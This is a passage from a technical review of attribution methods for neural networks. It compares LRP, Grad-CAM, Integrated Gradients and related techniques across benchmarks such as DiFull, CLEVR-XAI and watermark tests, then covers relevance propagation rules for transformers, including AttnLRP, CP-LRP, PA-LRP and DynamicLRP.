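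TRACE improves insertion but makes deletion slightly worse, because insertion tests whether the marked pixels are sufficient to restore the output, while deletion tests whether they are necessary for it. Suppose that y = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 5. After both are removed, restoring either one brings y back to 5, but lowering y in the first place requires removing both.

For the same reason, there may be no single set of decisive regions. Gu and colleagues searched for masks of different sizes on 100 photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on images and captions. On average, 36.5% of the eight highest-ranked regions in a 16-region mask also appeared in the eight-region mask, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Some of the difference between masks comes from the randomness of a short search, but the masks clearly don't grow by adding regions to a fixed core, so a map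 that misses one good set may have found another. The comparison does not include LRP, Excitation Backprop or RAP.

Software testers use attribution maps for a related purpose. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, look for changes to an image that make a network switch to another class. They confine the changes to "decision-critical regions", which they build from the top 10% of pixels in a map by drawing boxes around connected groups and merging nearby boxes. They compared three methods for choosing the regions:

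| Network and data | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 2,552 | 3,656 | 3,829 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4,604 | 4,846 | 5,265 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5,115 | 6,236 | 5,604 |

Each number is the count of altered images whose predicted class changed, with the same limit on alterations for every method. Grad-CAM came last on all six networks in the study, and the best method depended on the data. Allowing changes anywhere in the image reduced SmoothGrad's count by 40–53%, so concentrating the changes helped. But Duan and colleagues did not try random regions of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the maps. The count also measures sensitivity to change, which is different from what produced the original score.

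### Image grids with disconnected parts

A cleaner test prevents part of an image from affecting the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele ran such a test on grids of four photographs in a 2022 paper, which they extended in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

The grid pointing game, an existing test, arranges four photographs of different classes in a grid. The score is the share of a map's positive total that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so a uniform map scores 25%. However, the network takes the whole grid as input, so if two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the logit for the other breed. A map that marks both photographs would then be right.

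Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a setting they call DiFull. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own copy of the final classification layers. The logit for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any score assigned to them is an error. To expose methods that simply detect features of the class, they put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. Such methods will mark both.

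They also compared all methods at the same layers. Researchers normally compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients at the pixels, so Grad-CAM has to explain only a small part of the network. The table summarises the results for VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Method | Ordinary grid, pixels | Ordinary grid, last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Marks both copies of the class |
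| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Close to chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule in most convolutional layers | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |

Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over Integrated Gradients therefore comes from the layer at which it is computed. Grad-CAM fails in DiFull because it averages the gradients, which can assign attribution to positions with no influence on the output. LayerCAM avoids this problem by skipping the averaging.

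Gradient methods get nearly perfect results on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, however poor the map is elsewhere. DiFull can't show whether a method finds the right pixels within the correct photograph. Rao and colleagues therefore treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

LRP was the best method overall on the ordinary grid, but only with suitable settings. The successful version used LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layers, the zᴮ rule in the first convolutional layer and the z⁺ rule in the other convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues then replaced the z⁺ rule with LRP-γ and varied γ. When γ was 0.01 or less, the maps located the photographs poorly, especially at the pixel level. Results were good with the common value of 0.25 and with larger values, up to the limit where LRP-γ becomes the z⁺ rule.

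They attribute this to the signs of the relevance. A rule that ignores negative contributions keeps the signs from the last convolutional layer, where even LRP-ε locates the right photograph. The lower layers then add detail but hardly change which quarter of the grid is positive. This fits the finding that upper layers control the brightness of regions in composite LRP, while convergence determines the pattern within them. The grid test measures only how relevance divides among four large regions, so a method can do very well on it and still get the details wrong.

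LRP succeeds in DiFull, but Rao and colleagues constructed a network with the same outputs in which the z⁺ rule gives high scores to pixels that can't affect the logit. The same happens to x₃ in the small network if the inputs can't be negative.

Blurring greatly improves Integrated Gradients. After Rao and colleagues smoothed its pixel maps for VGG-19 with a filter 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels, it beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur lets scattered positive and negative scores cancel, leaving the net score for each region. Blurring did not reliably help gradient × input in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation centres the activations, which makes the signs of individual contributions nearly arbitrary, and much of the evidence ends up in the biases, which gradient × input leaves out.

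### Questions about artificial scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests explanations without altering the images or the network. The network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what colour a particular object is. Each of the 10,000 scenes contains three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, and the software that generates the questions records which objects matter to each one. There are 39,761 simple questions with one target object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or spatial relations.

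The paper introduces two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total relevance that lies on the target objects. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top K pixels that lie on the targets, where K is the number of pixels the targets contain. Neither measure requires a map to cover an object evenly. The paper applies them to ten methods, including LRP, Excitation Backprop and Grad-CAM, and reports that some results contradict earlier comparisons.

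The questions make this a better test of selectivity than ordinary photographs. An ImageNet classifier detects the same features whichever class is being explained, and only its final layers combine them differently, so the paper argues that similar maps for two classes are unsurprising. Here the network also processes the question, so two questions about one scene should give different maps.

The plain background rules out shortcuts such as snow behind huskies, but it doesn't quite guarantee that the network uses only the target's pixels. To find "the small sphere", a network may also have to process the large sphere to rule it out. A map that marked both would then be faithful, but it would score worse on these measures for marking the second object.

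### Watermarks and lightness

In a well-known success for LRP, its maps for a classifier that separated horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared mostly in one class, and researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to use it. *Feature salience* tests whether such a map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier did not rely on it.

The researchers used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks on three versions of them. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the class. The second was balanced, with the watermark on half of each class, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC for separating dogs from cats (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer informative. Networks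 trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

If maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should get much higher scores in the first group. The researchers divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and 1 for the same images without one, regardless of what the network had learned. The table shows how much of the ratio's variation two factors explain for networks trained on the first two versions.

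| Source of the map | Whether the image has a watermark | Whether the watermark was a clue in training |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| The image's own pixel values | 51% | 0% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% |

The last two rows involve no network, so training can't affect them. The right-hand column is the important one. A faithful map may well score the area higher when it contains a watermark, but the score should also depend heavily on whether the network learned to rely on the watermark.

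The networks classified just as well when the colour code was reversed so that dark pixels got high numbers, but LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area lower scores than the same area without a watermark. This is explained by the rule's relation to gradient × input, since bright pixels now had values near zero. LRP-αβ still gave the watermark higher scores, as the edge filter did. LRP-ε therefore seems to follow pixel values, while LRP-αβ seems to follow edges.

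A second experiment changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained with lightness as a clue to the class again relied on it heavily, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the clue became useless. Both LRP rules and Integrated Gradients gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the networks were trained.

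Some features of the design may exaggerate the problem. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which could show that one network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" and another doesn't. A network trained on the balanced version may also use the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract it from the fur underneath, in which case marking it would be correct. The study used one type of convolutional network and default settings, and it did not test composite LRP, Grad-CAM, Excitation Backprop or RAP. Still, someone who saw only an LRP map with a bright watermark could not have told which network had learned the shortcut. They would have had to remove the watermark and see whether the predictions changed.

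### No ranking holds across the tests

| Test | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Covering with blurred patches | LRP variants, Guided Backprop | Gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients |
| ROAR, large photographs | SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Gradient, Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients |
| Removing the lowest-ranked 8% | RAP | Other methods with negative scores |
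| Ordinary grid, pixels | LRP with the z⁺ rule or a large enough γ | Gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM |
| DiFull | Gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP | Grad-CAM |
| Watermark as a clue | None | LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Integrated Gradients |

Guided Backprop is among the best methods when the test blurs patches, but it is no better than random in ROAR. Grad-CAM does well in ROAR on CIFAR-10 but fails in DiFull, where Integrated Gradients is nearly perfect.

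The most consistent result is that unsmoothed gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps do poorly at the level of single pixels on photographs. All three score poorly in the blurred-patch test and on the ordinary grid, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients also score poorly in ROAR. This is partly because ROAR and the grid both favor smooth maps, as the gains from blurring show. LRP does well in two tests of photographs, but its results on the grid depend on γ, and in the watermark study neither LRP map showed much sign of what the network had learned.

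The table has no direct test of Excitation Backprop. The closest evidence is the grid result for the z⁺ rule, which uses the same matrices as Excitation Backprop in the convolutional layers, but Rao and colleagues used LRP-ε near the output. The table's only result for RAP concerns the pixels it ranks lowest.

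## Relevance propagation in transformers

The rules above were designed for weighted sums and ReLUs, which make up most of a convolutional network. Transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers, also contain attention layers, which need their own rules.

### What attention computes

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small patches in an image. An attention layer lets each token draw on the others. It computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by every token's key to get a score for each, converts the scores into attention weights with softmax, and uses these to average the values:

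output = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key vector. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·8 = 5.

The older rules don't cover three parts of this design. The first is the weighted sum in attention, where the 0.75 and the 4 both depend on the input, so a rule has to divide the credit for their product between them. In an ordinary weighted sum, training fixes the weights, so all the credit goes to the activation. The second is softmax, which makes every attention weight depend on all the scores. The third is the normalisation layers, which divide all of a token's activations by a measure of their overall size.

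### The AttnLRP rules

AttnLRP has a rule for each of the three. When two computed quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance. In the example, the two products contribute 3 and 2 to the output of 5, so the attention weights get 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. If both factors received the full contribution, the total would double to 10. The equal split also follows from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product.

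For softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation around the actual scores:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · ( R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σₖ R(aₖ) )

where zᵢ is a token's score and aᵢ its attention weight. The first token's score gets 1.10·(1.5 − 0.75·2.5) ≈ −0.41, and the second gets 0. The first is negative because raising that score would shift attention towards a value of 4, which is below the current average of 5.

The attention weights had 2.5 units of relevance, but the scores receive −0.41. A bias term absorbs the difference. The AttnLRP paper argues that this is legitimate because softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero, and it counts the absorbed relevance as conserved. Even so, the map over the tokens no longer adds up to the logit. Earlier methods forced the relevance back onto the scores, which can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next propagation rule then divides by that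 zero. On the language model LLaMa 2-7B, two such variants produced relevances with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem, a loss of relevance. Doubling all of a token's activations also doubles the number they are divided by, so the result hardly changes. Gradient × input therefore sums to almost zero across the layer, and nearly all the relevance would be assigned to the bias. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant and passing the relevance through unchanged.

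*AttnLRP* derives all these rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, expanding softmax around the actual input and normalisation around zero. Sixt and Landgraf had criticised Deep Taylor Decomposition for allowing this freedom in choosing reference points. The rules' numerical stability is a better argument for them than this derivation.

AttnLRP is still close to gradient × input. In the two-token example, every AttnLRP score is exactly half the gradient × input score. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this similarity to compute relevance in a single backward pass. It multiplies the input by a gradient whose calculation is changed at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers.

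### Sending relevance only through the values

CP-LRP is simpler and older. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. The output is then a weighted sum of the values, and LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 3 and 2. The queries and keys receive no relevance, so the map shows which content the layer passed on but not why it attended to that content.

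Published results for CP-LRP may not all come from the same procedure, because early implementations passed relevance through the attention blocks but skipped the fully connected blocks between them (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*).

### Results against gradient methods

The AttnLRP paper reports deletion tests on 3,200 ImageNet photographs and 4,000 texts from each of two collections. The tests set pixels or whole tokens to zero, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked, and measure the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. The table includes a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

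| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

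AttnLRP ranks first in every column, but on photographs its attention rules contribute little to that lead. Changing the rule for the linear layers from LRP-ε to LRP-γ raises CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and adding the AttnLRP rules raises it by only another 0.13. Vision transformers, like deep convolutional networks, produce noisy maps, and LRP-γ suppresses the noise. The language models showed no visible noise, so AttnLRP uses LRP-ε for them, and its lead over CP-LRP there comes from its attention rules.

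The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP was widest on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that multiplies computed quantities in its fully connected layers as well as in attention. When the model answered questions about a text, the highest-ranked token lay inside the correct answer in 96% of cases for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the figures were 94% and 91%. CP-LRP had no published rules for Mixtral's extra products, so the AttnLRP paper had to supply them.

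They also used relevance to find neurons inside a small language model, Phi-1.5. For a prompt about where ice bears live, one highly relevant neuron responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated another neuron, found with a prompt about sweets, the model's answer changed from the Arctic to a candy store. This confirms that the two neurons together can change the answer, but not that the sizes of their relevance scores were correct.

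*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) also favours LRP. It tested three transformers that process gene activity data from single cells, two of them based on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. When the researchers masked genes in order of relevance, LRP was more faithful than Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and attention rollout on all three models. Gradient × input scored below zero on two of them. But the researchers chose each model's combination of LRP rules with the same kind of test, which gives LRP an advantage over methods with fewer settings to tune.

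### One product, two maps

Implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, demands that two networks computing the same function get the same map. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows that AttnLRP's product rule violates it, using the function

y = x₁·x₂·x₃

with inputs (2, 3, 4), so that y = 24. A network can multiply x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃. The last multiplication gives 12 units of relevance to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁·x₂, which splits them equally, so the map is (6, 6, 12). If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the map is (12, 6, 6).

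| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split in one step, Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | – |
| Gradient × input, leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The gradient satisfies the axiom because it is defined using only the inputs and the output. A tiny increase in x₁ raises y by 12 times as much, so the chain rule gives 12 for either order of multiplication. Leave-one-out, which removes one input and records the fall in the output, is invariant for the same reason. Here, removing any factor lowers y by 24 in either order.

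The table's third row suggests a partial remedy for the problem, which comes from applying the two-factor rule twice. If the software treats a product of three factors as a single operation, AttnLRP's rule gives each factor a third of the relevance, or (8, 8, 8). The researchers similarly propose treating larger blocks of attention as one unit, but they haven't developed a rule for this.

Whether LRP satisfies the axiom depends on the rule and the network, as Sarpong and Commey also note. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 satisfies it and the z⁺ rule does not.

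In attention, the factors are the queries, keys and values. Multiplying queries by keys first gives the values half the relevance and the other two a quarter each. Multiplying keys by values first gives the queries half instead. Ordinary attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out the second order, but some models omit it. One such model, trained on handwritten digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, reached about 85% accuracy. Computing it in both orders with the same weights produced two AttnLRP maps that had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

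Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so invariance doesn't guarantee a good match. The correlation may be negative partly because the researchers divided each map by its sum, which reverses every sign if the sum is negative.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

The main experiment used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to judge the sentiment of sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, the researchers masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit. The removal score in the table is the difference in results between removing the lowest-ranked tokens first and removing the highest-ranked tokens first. A higher score is better.

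| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP matches leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST, but the two perform nearly equally well on IMDB. The researchers attribute the SST gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule, partly because a first-order approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token. Skipping softmax only in layers 7 to 12 raised the SST correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 when skipping it only in layers 1 to 6. But CP-LRP also gives the values all the relevance instead of half, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the product rule.

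Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard too. On IMDB, its removal score is less than half that of either LRP method. One likely reason is that long reviews are repetitive, so removing one of two similar sentences changes little even if the two together determine the output. The removal test on IMDB also masked blocks of 16 tokens, which is less suited to a ranking of single tokens.

The result also depends on how one removes a token. In the two-token example, setting the first token's value to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting only the second's to zero lowers it by 2. These are the CP-LRP scores. Masking a token, as the researchers did, makes softmax give all the attention to the other one. Without the first token the output rises from 5 to 8, and without the second it falls to 4, so the leave-one-out scores are −3 and 1. Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP gives the first token's value a negative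 score.

The AttnLRP team does not seem to have published a reply to the critique. Their paper had already recommended skipping the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters, since this also reduces noise and lowers faithfulness only slightly. The critique, which appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025, covers one language model and a toy network, so it doesn't overturn AttnLRP's results on larger models.

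### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that existing LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to this positional information. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector. If the token contributes 3 to one component of the sum and the position contributes 1, and that component has a relevance of 8, LRP-0 gives 6 to the token and 2 to the position. A map that shows only the token's share leaves out the 2, which breaks conservation.

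Many language models, including LLaMa, instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. The new method, PA-LRP, assigns to the rotation half of the relevance reaching the rotated queries and keys. It collects this relevance separately for each layer and adds the positive parts to the token's score. The table shows areas under the output curve in one of the paper's language-model tests, where a larger area is better.

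| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP's gains are consistent but small. On DeiT, a vision transformer, it was better at finding dispensable patches in all three model sizes. When the highest-ranked patches were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons.

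Bakish and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, attribute the gains to the recovered relevance, but their own results complicate this explanation. Without the step that collects positive relevance layer by layer, the score on film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Because the method drops the negative parts, the final map need not sum to the logit, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance. The positional maps spread over whole objects, while AttnLRP's highlight scattered patches, so some of the improvement on images may come from smoother maps.

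### Rules for single operations

Most LRP software has rules for whole layers, so each new network design needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) instead gives rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its method, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for calculating gradients. This record often lacks numbers that LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software discards both. DynamicLRP postpones the LRP calculation for that addition, continues down the network until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes it. In 15 models for images, text and sound, its rules covered 31,464 of 31,465 operations.

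The table compares the methods in deletion tests, except for the last row, which shows how often the top token lay in the correct answer.

| Model and data | Integrated Gradients | AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| LLaMa 3.2-1B, film reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| LLaMa 3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
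| BERT, questions | 0.438 | 0.517 | 0.579 |

Lee and colleagues describe DynamicLRP as matching or surpassing specialised versions of LRP, but it performs clearly worse than AttnLRP on LLaMa. They suggest that DynamicLRP spreads relevance over more tokens, while ranking-based tests give higher scores to sharp peaks. Both LRP methods beat Integrated Gradients in every comparison.

DynamicLRP's rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to absolute values. This matters in transformers, where a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. If the two parts are 13 and −6, as in the small network's output, they receive 4.79 and 2.21 of the 7 units of relevance. If a matrix multiplication computed the same sum, LRP-ε would apply instead and assign them about 13 and −6. The map therefore depends on which operation the programmer used, which is another failure of implementation invariance.

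*HiLRP* (2026) takes a similar approach for vision transformers, using rules for only four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of computed quantities, normalisation or gating, and aggregation. Each rule conserves relevance, so any combination of them does too, and there is no need to derive new rules for each design.

### Excitation Backprop and RAP

Neither Excitation Backprop nor RAP seems to have an established transformer version, though closely related methods exist for both. RAP's first step gives the same 4.79 and 2.21 as above, because both rules use absolute shares. DynamicLRP's rule for addition does not include RAP's other distinctive step, the equal subtraction.

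Excitation Backprop requires non-negative activations, but a transformer's values and normalised activations are often negative. The most similar methods use positive contributions instead of positive weights. *AttnLRP* lists a 2021 method by Voita, Sennrich and Titov that applied the z⁺ rule to attention but violated conservation in products and was numerically unstable. *Playing the Network Backward* applies LRP-αβ, which includes the z⁺ rule, to vision transformers, and avoids the conservation problem by holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does.

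Attention rollout resembles Excitation Backprop's random walk because the attention weights for each token are non-negative and add up to 1. Rollout's walk moves from token to token in proportion to these weights, with an extra term for the skip connections. But rollout ignores the value vectors and everything after the last attention layer, so its map is the same for every class.
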